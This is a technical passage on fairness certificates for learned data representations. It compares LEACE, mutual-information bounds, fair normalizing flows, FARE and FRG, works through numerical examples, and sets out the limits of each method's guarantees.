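More noise made the estimates more reliable. On Swiss Roll, once σ² exceeded 0.1, the estimate was higher than the disparity of every classifier Gitiaux and Rangwala tried. These classifiers had four to six hidden layers of 32 to 128 units. On Adult and Heritage Health, the estimates were too low with little noise but high enough with more. Gitiaux and Rangwala suggest raising σ until the estimates on training and test data agree, which is a sensible check but gives no guarantee against untested classifiers.

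The bound also limits only the average shortfall over all the samples an owner might have drawn. Jovanović and colleagues object that this guarantees nothing about the sample the owner actually has, and they ask for a limit that holds with high probability. An owner must also avoid releasing several independently noised copies of the same person's data, because a vendor could average m copies and reduce the noise's standard deviation by a factor of √m.

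### Guarantees that cover only linear vendors

An owner can give a guarantee that covers only some vendors instead of weakening the representation for everyone. The proof that turns a classifier into an adversary works within any family of models that includes, for each model, one that makes the opposite predictions. The performance of the best adversary in the family therefore limits how unfair any vendor in the family can be. This guarantee is useful if the owner can find that adversary or show that every adversary in the family fails.

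Linear concept erasure takes the second route. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear predictor of A can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the two groups have the same average representation:

E[Z | A = 0] = E[Z | A = 1]

One direction of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. If the groups' average representations are equal, a linear predictor has the same average score in both, so giving everyone that score is at least as good as using the predictor.

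Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal with a single formula and no adversarial training:

Z′ = Z − W⁺PW(Z − E[Z])

W rescales the representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the part that is correlated with A, which is a single direction when there are two groups, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This edit changes the data less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear edit (with a constant shift allowed) that equalises the group averages.

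Belrose and colleagues show that every linear predictor on Z′ satisfies "statistical parity", which they define as equal average scores across groups. This does not guarantee equal rates of positive decisions when a vendor applies a cut-off to the scores. In the earlier example with two prototypes, the groups' averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing, and a vendor could still reach a demographic parity distance of 0.5 with a single cut-off or 1 with two.

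Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies. Logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, and accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the sexes in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, only a fifth lower than the original. This figure is the more relevant one because a vendor trains its own classifier.

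Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) note in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that a vendor with a nonlinear predictor can recover the attribute after this kind of linear erasure, and they call nonlinear erasure "largely an open problem". Some methods first apply a fixed nonlinear transformation, called a kernel, and then erase linearly. Akbari and colleagues explain that this protects only against vendors whose predictors are linear after the same transformation. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can both stop every nonlinear adversary and leave the data useful, unless the owner knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the data could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and the owner would have to break the encryption to find what to remove.

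Jovanović and colleagues reject guarantees that cover only a restricted family of models, because the data owner can't control which model a vendor uses. An owner could enforce the restriction by running vendors' models on its own servers, but not if it sells the data.

Linear erasure is also easy to test badly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies hospitals that share embeddings of medical images. It points out that a fully trained linear classifier always has an AUC of 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. LEACE's formula guarantees this result, so it doesn't show whether the erasure works for new patients or against nonlinear vendors.

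They also prove that linear erasure can't protect an attribute both overall and among people with the same outcome if the outcome is related to the attribute and remains linearly predictable. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average representations of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0, and suppose these averages don't depend on the group. The difference between the groups' overall averages is then (p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of people with Y = 1. If p₁ and p₀ differ, the difference in averages is zero only if m₁ = m₀, and then no linear model can predict Y.

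He and colleagues found the resulting leak in chest X-rays. The hospital's authorised task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, new classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A vendor who knows the diagnoses could therefore learn about a treatment the hospital meant to hide.

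## Certificates computed without a trained adversary

Retraining a classifier can reveal unfairness in a representation but can't rule it out. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) tested representations from two adversarial methods and found that a new classifier could not predict the sensitive attribute from them. But after they rescaled the numbers in Z to a standard mean and variance, a routine step before training, the attribute was easy to predict with a model no more complex than the adversary used in training.

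To rule out such surprises, a data owner needs an upper bound on worst-case unfairness. Jovanović and colleagues list five requirements for a certificate that is useful in practice:

- **High probability.** It holds with a stated probability for the sample the owner has, and not only on average over samples the owner might have drawn.
- **Finite sample.** It allows for the size of that sample, instead of becoming correct only as the sample grows without limit.
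- **Any data.** It assumes nothing about the distribution of the data.
- **Any vendor.** It assumes nothing about the vendor's model.
- **Useful values.** It comes out below 1 on real datasets.

LAFTR's theorem applies to any data and any vendor but does not meet the other three requirements. Nobody can compute the best adversary's score for a neural network encoder, and the training adversary's score has no stated probability and does not account for sampling error. LAFTR therefore gives the owner no valid limit on any real dataset.

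Other methods fail to meet different requirements. Gitiaux and Rangwala's noise method limits only the average shortfall, and guarantees for linear vendors don't cover vendors that use other kinds of classifiers. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* provides individual fairness certificates, but only if the vendor proves a property of its own classifier.

The earlier example with a million codes showed that no method can meet all five requirements for every encoder. To get a useful certificate, owners must therefore limit how much information the encoder passes on, limit the number of values Z can take, or know more about the data than they can learn from a sample.

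### Limiting the information about group membership

The mutual information I(Z; A) is the amount by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about a person's group. Gupta and colleagues prove that it limits the demographic parity distance Δ of every classifier on Z:

I(Z; A) ≥ (1 − π) × f(πΔ) + π × f((1 − π)Δ)

Here π is group 1's share of the population, and f(v) is an increasing function close to v²/2 for small v. Information is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The right-hand side grows with Δ, so an owner who caps the information also caps the unfairness.

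In the three-value example, Z carries 0.066 nats of information about the group. The inequality limits Δ to 0.73, but the true worst case is 0.30. Much of this gap is avoidable, because the proof bounds Δ by the sum of |P₀(z) − P₁(z)| over all values, and Δ can never exceed half that sum. Replacing Δ with 2Δ on the right-hand side is therefore valid and lowers the limit to 0.36, the same as McNamara and colleagues' entropy bound.

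The slack is also large on real data. Luo and colleagues point to a result on Adult in which Z carried about 0.035 nats and the measured disparity was about 0.15. To promise 0.15 by the original inequality, the owner would have to reduce the information to 0.0025 nats. The correction raises that figure to about 0.010, which is still much stricter than 0.035. (The 0.15 comes from trained classifiers, so the true worst case may be higher and the real slack smaller.)

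Estimating the information is a further problem. An adversary gives only a lower bound on it, so Gupta and colleagues use an identity that holds when the encoder sees only X and adds random noise:

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A)

The first term is all the information Z contains about a person's features, and the second is the information it contains about them beyond the person's group. Comparing each person's distribution of Z with a fixed Gaussian gives an upper bound on the first term. A contrastive estimate gives a lower bound on the second by measuring how well a function can pick out each person's representation from those of others in the same group.

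The difference is an upper bound in theory. In training, however, they doubled the weight on the second term because this worked better, and the result is no longer an upper bound. Luo and colleagues add that the contrastive estimate reuses the same records in a way that tends to overstate the second term and so understate the information about the group.

An owner can avoid the second term by limiting all the information that Z reveals. Luo and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset, aiming for a disparity of at most 0.2 with 90% confidence. This meant limiting Z to 0.0044 nats, less than a hundredth of a bit, about a person's whole record. Disparity stayed near zero, far below the target, and the representation was correspondingly poor for prediction.

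### Knowing each group's distribution

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, compute the best adversary directly by using encoders that can run backwards. A normalizing flow is a neural network built from invertible steps. They train one flow for each group, f₀ and f₁, so that the two groups' outputs have similar distributions. If the owner knows the density p_a of records in group a, the density of that group's representations follows from the change-of-variables formula:

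log p_Z,a(z) = log p_a(x) + log |det(∂x/∂z)|, where x = f_a⁻¹(z)

The determinant corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around x. Comparing the two densities at each z gives the best adversary. The owner then only has to measure how well this adversary does on a sample. If the sample has about 3,500 people from each group, the true worst case exceeds the measured one by at most 0.05, with 95% confidence.

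Separate encoders can remove a gap without merging any values. In the three-value example, suppose the owner swaps the first and third values for everyone in group 1. Both groups then have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and worst-case unfairness drops from 0.30 to 0. Balunović and colleagues prove that matching values by probability rank gives the smallest possible distance for categorical data under invertible encoders. However, people with the first value in group 0 now look like people with the third value in group 1. If the first value predicts repayment in both groups, the swap hides this from the vendor. Balunović and colleagues therefore also offer a version that matches only records with the same predicted label.

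The method's weak point is its assumption that the owner knows the densities. If the estimate for each group is wrong by less than ε/2 in total variation distance, the true worst case can exceed the computed one by up to ε. But the owner usually can't compute ε. Jovanović and colleagues object that estimating densities with high confidence requires assuming they are smooth to some degree, so the method fails the "any data" requirement.

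On Adult, the density estimates gave a limit of 61.12% on an adversary's accuracy, equivalent to a worst-case unfairness of 0.22. The adversary that Balunović and colleagues trained stayed within this limit, reaching 59.56%, but an error in the density estimates could still hide a gap that another adversary would find. Against LAFTR's representation, an adversary of the kind used in training reached 72.05%, and a larger network reached 84.58%. Accuracy at predicting income was 84.43% with the flows and 86.09% with LAFTR.

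### FARE: an encoder with few possible outputs

FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders), by Jovanović and colleagues, uses an encoder that can output only k different values, with k at most 200 in their experiments. The owner can then count how many people from each group receive each value and derive the best adversary from the counts, without needing densities or noise.

The encoder is a decision tree. It starts with the full set of training records and repeatedly splits sets in two by a feature, such as age above or below 24. Each final set, called a leaf, is one cell of the representation. Everyone in a cell receives the same record, with the cell's median for each numerical feature and its most common value for each categorical one.

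An ordinary tree chooses the splits that best separate people by outcome, which would also separate the groups whenever group and outcome are related. FARE instead minimises a criterion with two parts:

FairGini = (1 − γ) × 2p_Y(1 − p_Y) + γ × [0.5 − 2p_A(1 − p_A)]

Here p_Y is the share of people in a leaf who have Y = 1, and p_A is the share who are in group 1. The first part is small when nearly everyone in the leaf has the same outcome, and the second is small when the leaf mixes the groups. The tree uses the split that gives the lowest average criterion over the two new leaves, weighted by leaf size.

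Suppose two possible splits each divide a set of people into equal halves:

| Split | Share with Y = 1 in each half | Share in group 1 in each half | FairGini, γ = 0 | FairGini, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By postcode | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| By savings | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The tree splits by postcode, which predicts the outcome better, when γ = 0, and by savings, which reveals nothing about the group, when γ = 0.5. The criterion also works when the groups differ in size. No tree can then make every leaf half and half, but the average of the criterion's second part is lowest when every leaf has the same mix of groups as the whole population, as demographic parity requires.

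A small tree is easy to inspect. One representation of US census data had just six cells, one of which held people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. The certificate works for any encoder with finitely many outputs, not just trees. Jovanović and colleagues also certified k-means clustering, which groups similar records without regard to fairness, but both its measured disparity and its certificates were much worse than the tree's.

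### From counts to a certificate

With k cells, the best adversary's balanced accuracy is

BA(h*) = ½ × Σᵢ max(P₀(zᵢ), P₁(zᵢ))

because it guesses the group in which each cell is more common. Bayes' rule rewrites this in terms of quantities that are easier to bound:

BA(h*) = Σᵢ p(zᵢ) × max(qᵢ(0) / 2q(0), qᵢ(1) / 2q(1))

Here p(zᵢ) is the share of the population in cell i, qᵢ(a) is group a's share of that cell, and q(a) is group a's share of the population. The owner knows none of these exactly, so FARE allows for error in each. The total chance of failure is 5%, divided among three steps.

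1. **Group sizes (0.5%).** The owner counts the groups in the training data and computes a confidence interval for each group's share of the population. Reusing the training data is safe here because the encoder has no effect on group sizes.
2. **The mix in each cell (4%).** On held-out validation data, the owner counts the groups in each cell and computes an upper limit for each group's share. There are k cells and two groups, so each limit may fail with probability 0.04/(2k). Combining these limits with the group sizes gives a number tᵢ, an upper limit on the "max" term for cell i.
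3. **Cell sizes (0.5%).** On a further sample of n people, the owner replaces each person with the tᵢ of their cell and takes the average. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to fall below its true mean, supplies a safety margin:

S* = average of tᵢ + (largest tᵢ − smallest tᵢ) × √(ln(1/0.005) / 2n)

The certificate is T* = 2S* − 1. If none of the three steps fails, no vendor's demographic parity distance can exceed it.

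The intervals for group sizes and cell mixes are Clopper–Pearson intervals, computed from the exact binomial distribution. If 250 of the 350 people in a cell belong to group 0, the upper limit is the share at which the probability of a count of 250 or fewer equals the permitted error. These intervals are also valid for small cells, where the usual normal approximation can make them too narrow.

The last step needs new people because Hoeffding's inequality requires numbers tᵢ that do not depend on the sample being averaged. But the step uses only each person's cell, so the owner doesn't need to know these people's groups. This helps when data on the sensitive attribute are scarce.

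The procedure extends to other fairness criteria. For equal opportunity, the owner runs it only on people with the advantaged outcome. For equalized odds, the owner runs it once for each outcome, using half the error allowance each time. With more than two groups, the owner certifies each pair and divides the allowance among the pairs. On health data, the equalized odds certificates became much looser as accuracy rose.

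### The three-value example with 1,000 people

Suppose the owner of the three-value representation has 1,000 held-out people to measure the cells' mixes, and another 1,000 to measure the cells' sizes. The groups are equally large and the owner knows this, so the first step is unnecessary and the "max" term is simply the larger group's share of the cell. If every count matches its expected value, the results are:

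| Cell | Group 0 | Group 1 | Larger group's share | Upper limit tᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 250 | 100 | 0.714 | 0.772 |
| Second | 150 | 150 | 0.500 | 0.573 |
| Third | 100 | 250 | 0.714 | 0.772 |

Without any allowance for error, the average share is 0.7 × 0.714 + 0.3 × 0.500 = 0.65, which gives the true worst case of 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30. With the upper limits, the average rises to 0.7125. The Hoeffding margin is

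(0.772 − 0.573) × √(5.30 / 2,000) = 0.0103

so S* = 0.7228 and the certificate is 2 × 0.7228 − 1 = 0.446, or about 0.45. Sampling error has added 0.15 to the limit. Most of this comes from uncertainty about the mix in each cell, and only 0.02 from the Hoeffding margin. If the owner had just 1,000 people in total and used half for each step, the certificate would be about 0.50.

More data brings the certificate closer to the truth:

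| People in each of the two samples | Certificate | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The certificate becomes looser as the number of cells grows. Suppose the encoder splits each of the three values into ten equally common values with the same mix of groups. The true worst case is still 0.30, because the split reveals nothing new about group membership. But each cell now contains only 30 or 35 of the 1,000 people, and the error allowance has to cover 30 cells instead of three, so the certificate rises to about 0.76.

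Jovanović and colleagues saw the same pattern when they changed the maximum number of leaves. With settings that favoured accuracy, raising the maximum from 3 to 50 increased accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2% and reduced the measured disparity from 0.081 to 0.058, but the certificate rose from 0.138 to 0.303. Some of this rise may be real, because finer cells can give an adversarial vendor more information to exploit, and the rest is sampling error. The owner can't tell the two apart from the certificate alone.

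### Results on census and health data

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on income data from the US census, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on the Heritage Health data, with age (split at 60) as the sensitive attribute. They set aside 10% to 50% of the training data for validation and computed every certificate at 95% confidence.

A small neural network trained on one representation of the Health dataset predicted the Charlson label with 79.3% accuracy. Its demographic parity distance was 26.2%, and the certificate was 39.1%. Another 24 classifiers, trained on the same representation to imitate a range of vendors, included neural networks, logistic regression, random forests and decision trees. Half of them were trained to predict the Charlson label, and the other half to predict the age group so that they would discriminate as much as possible.

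All 24 classifiers stayed below 39.1%. Some of those trained only for accuracy were more unfair than the original network, so an owner who had tested only that network would have underestimated the unfairness possible even from a vendor who wasn't trying to discriminate. The discriminating classifiers are a reasonable test, because a flexible model needs only to learn which group to guess in each cell. They may have fallen slightly short of the worst case, because they were trained for plain accuracy in guessing the group, and one age group made up only about 35% of the records. The certificate depends on the proof, and the experiment is mainly a check that the proof was applied correctly.

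Restricting the encoder reduced accuracy only slightly on the main tasks. FARE's most accurate representations were at most 1.5 percentage points behind a classifier trained on the raw features, and doubling the national census data by adding a second year left this gap almost unchanged. At a given level of measured disparity, FARE's accuracy was similar to or better than that of the other methods. Some of its certificates were as low as the disparities measured for other methods. FARE was also much faster, taking 3 seconds on the California data, compared with 19 minutes for the normalizing flows and 57 minutes for the method of Gupta and colleagues.

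Certificates were tighter on the national census data, with about 1.4 million training records, than on the California data, with about 166,000. Jovanović and colleagues also copied the California dataset up to 32 times to imitate a larger sample, and the certificates tightened considerably. This only indicates what more data might achieve, because a data owner can't validly tighten a certificate by copying records.

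The 95% confidence applies to one encoder, chosen before anyone looks at the held-out data. The published plots show the best certificates among many encoders, and a certificate picked as the best of many is more likely to be too low. An owner who wants to choose freely among 50 encoders can keep the 95% confidence by dividing the 5% allowance by 50. In the three-value example, this would raise the certificate modestly, from 0.45 to about 0.51.

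### Certificates for new tasks

FARE's demographic parity certificates also hold for new tasks. Jovanović and colleagues computed them for representations used to predict five of the insurance claim labels from the Heritage Health data. For each label, they picked the representation with the highest accuracy among those whose measured disparity was at most 0.20, then repeated this with a limit of 0.05. The certificates differ between labels only because the chosen representations differ.

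The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, which Pouget and colleagues report for four of these labels in their version of the dataset.

| New label | Accuracy, disparity ≤ 0.20 | Certificate | Accuracy, disparity ≤ 0.05 | Certificate | Always guessing the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISCHRT | 79.3% | 0.73 | 78.7% | 0.57 | – |
| NEUMENT | 73.2% | 0.72 | 72.1% | 0.43 | 71.4% |
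| ARTHSPIN | 74.4% | 0.55 | 69.5% | 0.12 | 67.9% |
| METAB3 | 69.8% | 0.48 | 66.1% | 0.12 | 65.1% |
| MSC2A3 | 67.4% | 0.48 | 63.0% | 0.12 | 61.9% |

Of the four methods compared, only FARE could bring the measured disparity below 0.05 on all five labels. But predictions from its representations with certificates of 0.12 were at most 1.6 percentage points more accurate than guessing. The more useful representations had certificates of about 0.5 or higher. On METAB3 and MSC2A3, the normalizing flows reached 75.0% and 73.0% accuracy, more than five points above FARE, with a measured disparity of at most 0.20, but they had no certificate that holds for any data.

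A certificate of 0.72 is valid but not very reassuring, because it would allow a vendor to approve 80% of one age group and 8% of the other. It still rules out the near-total separation possible with the original records, for which Balunović and colleagues computed a distance of 0.99. But it gives little reassurance about an indifferent vendor, since Pouget and colleagues found a disparity of only 0.24 when they trained an ordinary classifier to predict NEUMENT from the raw data.

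The transfer test also let the owner choose the best representation for each label, which real owners cannot do because they do not know the labels. An owner who serves many vendors must choose one representation in advance and accept its certificate for all of them. That certificate may also be much higher than the limit the owner wanted, as Luo and colleagues often found when comparing FARE with their own method.

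## Certificates that test an adversary on held-out data

FARE computes a certificate after training, so the owner cannot set its value in advance. An owner who has promised a regulator a limit of 0.1 needs a method that starts from that limit. FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees), a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues, lets the owner choose a limit ε on worst-case unfairness and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it before training. FRG then returns either an encoder or the message "no solution found".

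FRG trains an adversary on the finished encoder and measures how well that adversary does on people whom neither model has seen. It doesn't restrict the encoder to a few possible outputs, but it has to assume that this adversary is the best possible one.

### What ε and δ promise

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the promise is

P(FRG releases an encoder with worst-case unfairness above 0.1) ≤ 0.05

The probability is over the random sample of people the owner happens to have. Returning no encoder counts as keeping the promise.

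This guarantee applies to the whole procedure, which is weaker than a guarantee about the encoder the owner receives. Suppose FRG proposes only unfair encoders and its test wrongly passes 5% of them. The guarantee holds, yet every released encoder is unfair. In general, the proportion of released encoders that are unfair can be as high as δ divided by the proportion of runs that release one. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, δ was 0.1 and at least 90% of runs returned an encoder, so the ceiling was 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. If an owner's settings almost always lead to "no solution found", the guarantee provides little assurance that an encoder from a rare successful run is fair.

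### From candidate to release

FRG has five steps:

1. Split the data into a training set and a held-out set. In the experiments, the held-out set was 10% of the data available for training.
2. Use the training set to find a candidate encoder that keeps as much information as possible while its estimated unfairness stays below ε with some margin.
3. Freeze the candidate and train a separate adversary to predict A from Z, again on the training set.
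4. Run the adversary on the held-out people and compute an upper confidence bound on its demographic parity distance.
5. Release the encoder if the bound is at most ε. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The candidate in step 2 is a variational autoencoder, which gives each person a probability distribution over representations. Training maximises

E[log p(X | Z, A)] − KL(q(Z | X, A) ‖ N(0, I))

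subject to the fairness constraint. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction by a decoder that also receives A, as in LAFTR. The second keeps each person's distribution close to a standard Gaussian. The constraint enters the objective with a weight λ, which plays the role of LAFTR's γ, but training adjusts λ to meet the limit, so the owner doesn't have to guess it.

During this search, an adversary takes only one to ten gradient steps for each new version of the encoder, so it may be poorly fitted to the current version. This doesn't affect the guarantee, which depends only on the later test and holds for any candidate encoder, however the owner found it. An unfair encoder passes that test only if the confidence bound falls below the encoder's true unfairness, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid.

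The search repeatedly reuses the same training set, so a candidate that barely meets the limit there will often fail on new people. FRG therefore inflates the bound during the search by a factor α, set to 2 in the main experiments. The inflated constraint in the paper is α × (bound − ε) ≤ 0, but multiplying by a positive number can't change which encoders satisfy it. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method that doubled the width of the confidence interval, which does create a margin.

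Whatever the exact formula in the code, α mattered in a strict test on Adult with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01:

| α | Runs that returned an encoder | Average AUC | Average demographic parity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0% | – | – |
| 1.75 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.25 to 3.0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Every candidate failed when inflation was too low, and when it was too high, the encoder passed but predictions from it were no better than guessing. α made little difference with δ = 0.1 and the limits used in the main experiments.

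### Demographic parity distance as a covariance

FRG's adversary should be the most unfair classifier that anyone could build on Z. As Luo and colleagues show, this is the one whose predictions have the largest absolute covariance with group membership. To derive this, let π be group 1's share of the population, and let r₀ and r₁ be the two groups' rates of positive predictions. Then

E[ŶA] = π r₁

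E[Ŷ] = (1 − π) r₀ + π r₁

Cov(Ŷ, A) = E[ŶA] − E[Ŷ] E[A] = π r₁ − π[(1 − π) r₀ + π r₁] = π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₀)

Since A is 0 or 1, its variance is π(1 − π). Dividing by it and taking the absolute value gives

|Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A) = |r₁ − r₀|

which is the demographic parity distance. For the lender with 200 applicants, E[ŶA] is 35/200 = 0.175 and E[Ŷ] is 87/200 = 0.435. The covariance is 0.175 − 0.435 × 0.5 = −0.0425, and dividing its absolute value by 0.25 gives 0.17, as before.

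In practice, Luo and colleagues found that training the adversary to predict A with standard gradient-based methods was enough. This can fail when the groups differ in size. In the earlier example with a 5% group, an adversary that predicted the more likely group put everybody in the larger one and found no gap. Against such an adversary, the encoder would pass FRG's test at any ε. The owner can avoid this by maximising the covariance directly or by setting the adversary's cut-off at group 1's share of the population.

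### The confidence bound

To measure the adversary, FRG pairs each held-out person from one group with a held-out person from the other. The difference between the adversary's two guesses is −1, 0 or 1, and its expected value is the difference between the groups' rates. With m pairs, an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation s, the confidence interval is

d̄ ± t × s / √m

where t is the 1 − δ/2 percentile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The bound is the larger of the two endpoints in absolute value.

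In the three-value example, the best adversary's rates are 0.5 and 0.8. With 1,000 held-out people, the owner has 500 pairs with an average difference of 0.30 and a standard deviation of about 0.64. For δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.056 and the bound is about 0.36.

The t-interval assumes that the average difference is roughly normal, which requires many pairs. Suppose a rare value occurs for 2% of group 0 and nobody in group 1, and the adversary has learned to detect it. With 100 pairs, there is a 13% chance that the value never appears. Every difference is then 0, the interval has zero width, and the owner computes a bound of 0 when the true value is 0.02. This 13% chance of an invalid bound already exceeds a δ of 0.1.

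Hoeffding's inequality needs no such assumption, but Luo and colleagues found it too conservative. In Adult, the held-out set has about 2,500 people, about 800 of them women. With 800 pairs and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.087, so no encoder could pass at ε = 0.04 or 0.08, two of the four limits they tested. They leave a comparison of other intervals to future work. Exact binomial intervals for each group's rate, like those in FARE, would be valid for small samples and narrower than Hoeffding's.

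For more than two groups, FRG trains an adversary to predict a person's group and computes a separate interval for every combination of predicted and actual group. With five groups, FRG divides δ among 25 intervals. Equal opportunity and equalized odds need outcome labels, and for these criteria FRG runs the test separately among people with the same outcome.

### Why a failed candidate ends the run

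If an encoder fails the test, FRG forbids training another and testing it on the same held-out people, because each test gives an unfair encoder another chance to pass by luck. If ten unfair encoders each have an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The owner would then release an unfair encoder with a stated failure probability of only 10%.

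As with FARE, an owner who plans for ten attempts can divide δ by ten, which widens the interval. This is still necessary with fresh held-out data, because every new test adds its own chance of error.

The same problem arises when the owner tunes step sizes or network sizes by checking which settings pass. Luo and colleagues created additional datasets for tuning and then kept the settings fixed across new training sets of the same size. An owner with a single dataset must set aside part of it for tuning.

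### The retest of LAFTR and five other methods

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six methods on three datasets. Where the comparison allowed it, they used labels for the main task to train four of the methods: LAFTR, CFAIR, FARE and the contrastive method of Gupta and colleagues (FCRL). The other two, ICVAE and LMIFR, limit the estimated amount of information that the representation carries.

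| Dataset | People | Sensitive attribute | Main task | Other tasks | Limits tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 41,000 | Gender | Income | Predict gender | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Heritage Health | 55,000 | Gender | Charlson index | Predict age over 50; predict gender | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| California census income | 195,000 | Marital status (5 groups) | Income | Predict marital status | 0.16 to 0.48 |

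The researchers trained each method 20 times at each limit ε, on randomly drawn training sets, with δ = 0.1. They then trained ordinary classifiers on the representations and counted how often the demographic parity distance exceeded ε on test data. They simulated an adversarial vendor by predicting the sensitive attribute, and tested transfer to a new label by predicting age on Heritage Health.

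| Method | Main task | Transfer to age | Predicting the sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRG | Kept the limit in at least 90% of runs | Kept it in at least 90% of runs | Kept it in at least 90% of runs |
| FARE | Usually kept it | Usually kept it | Usually kept it |
| ICVAE | Usually kept it on Adult and Health | Broke it more often than on the main task | Broke it more often |
| LMIFR | Often broke it | Broke it more often | Broke it more often |
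| LAFTR | Often broke it | Broke it more often | Broke it more often |
| FCRL | Often broke it | No increase reported | Broke it more often |
| CFAIR | Often broke it | No increase reported | Broke it more often |

Smaller limits led to more failures among the rival methods. "Often" here means at a rate of 10% or more, the level that Luo and colleagues treat as non-trivial.

The failures on the main task are striking because each rival's settings were chosen, where possible, to meet the limit on validation data. But not all of these failures show that a representation contained hidden group information. A classifier whose true distance is exactly ε will have a measured distance above ε in about half of all test samples. FRG includes a margin for this sampling variation, and a data owner using LAFTR could add one by aiming for a lower limit.

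The rival methods do worse when a classifier tries to predict the sensitive attribute than they do on the main task. On Heritage Health, FCRL, CFAIR and LAFTR gave some of the best combinations of AUC and fairness on the main task, but they consistently broke the limit when the classifier tried to predict gender. An owner who checked only the main task would have missed these violations.

Luo and colleagues also trained FRG with and without labels for the main task on Adult and Heritage Health. Labels improved the predictions only slightly. Luo and colleagues suggest that a more predictive candidate also reveals more about the group, so it is more likely to fail the test. Lowering δ from 0.15 to 0.01 had little effect on predictions at small ε, so on Adult an owner could require 99% confidence and still get nearly the same predictive performance.

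### How much 20 runs can show

A method that keeps the limit in at least 90% of 20 runs fails at most twice. Even 20 runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 14%, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Two failures are compatible with a rate of up to 28%. To show a rate below 10%, the researchers would have needed at least 29 runs without a failure.

The training sets also overlap, since each is drawn at random from the same dataset, so 20 runs provide less information than 20 independent samples would. But FRG did well at all 13 combinations of dataset and limit, which is better evidence than the result for any one of them. The experiments are consistent with the promised 10%, but they can't confirm it for a particular dataset and limit.

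### A bound on one adversary

FRG's test removes two weaknesses of LAFTR's training adversary by training a new adversary against a fixed encoder and scoring it on held-out people. But the test still misses any group information that the new adversary's architecture can't detect or that its training set is too small to reveal. Adding held-out people only brings the bound closer to this adversary's own demographic parity distance, which may be far below the worst case.

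For example, suppose the owner uses the earlier encoder with a million codes on data from 10,000 people and holds out 1,000 of them. The adversary can identify the group of only about 0.9% of new people and guesses for the rest. With δ = 0.1, FRG's bound would be about 0.06, but the worst-case unfairness is 1.

Luo and colleagues list the assumption of an optimal adversary among FRG's limitations. However, they reject one way of bounding the information in Z because it relies on adversarial training, and an underperforming adversary would make the bound too low. FRG also relies on adversarial training, so the same objection applies to it.

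The results of the strict Adult test also give reason to doubt its adversary. With about 800 women held out and δ = 0.01, an adversary that labels 10% of each sex as women has a margin of error of about 0.038, so no encoder could pass against it at ε = 0.035. Yet every run with α = 2 passed. The adversary may have put almost everyone in the larger group. Alternatively, the code may have averaged predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no guesses, or used the same people in several pairs, which would make the interval too narrow. The vendors' classifiers in the experiments also trained with cross-entropy, so they could miss the same information as the adversary.

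An owner can strengthen the test by running several adversaries on the same held-out people and releasing the encoder only if it passes against all of them. Unlike testing several encoders, this needs no correction to δ. If one of the adversaries truly exceeds ε, the encoder is released only if that adversary's test errs, which has probability at most δ. The owner must fix the adversaries before looking at the held-out data. Adding adversaries also makes "no solution found" a more likely result.

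The adversaries should include different kinds of model. Kenfack and colleagues trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on several fair representations of census data from Alabama. A method that removes only linear correlation with the sensitive attribute worked best for logistic regression. Sohn and colleagues found that results with images also depended on the downstream model. FAAP, a rival method, improved fairness less for a smaller downstream network than for the network used upstream, so an owner can't assume that a less powerful vendor model will be fairer.

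### FRG and FARE on the same example

FARE doesn't train an adversary, so it avoids the risk of training one badly. However, its bound must allow for error in every cell, while FRG's must allow for error in only one classifier's rates. The table gives both bounds for the three-value example at 95% confidence. The true worst case is 0.30 in every row.

| Held-out people and conditions | FARE's certificate | FRG's bound |
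|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, optimal adversary | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 people, optimal adversary | 0.45 | 0.34 |
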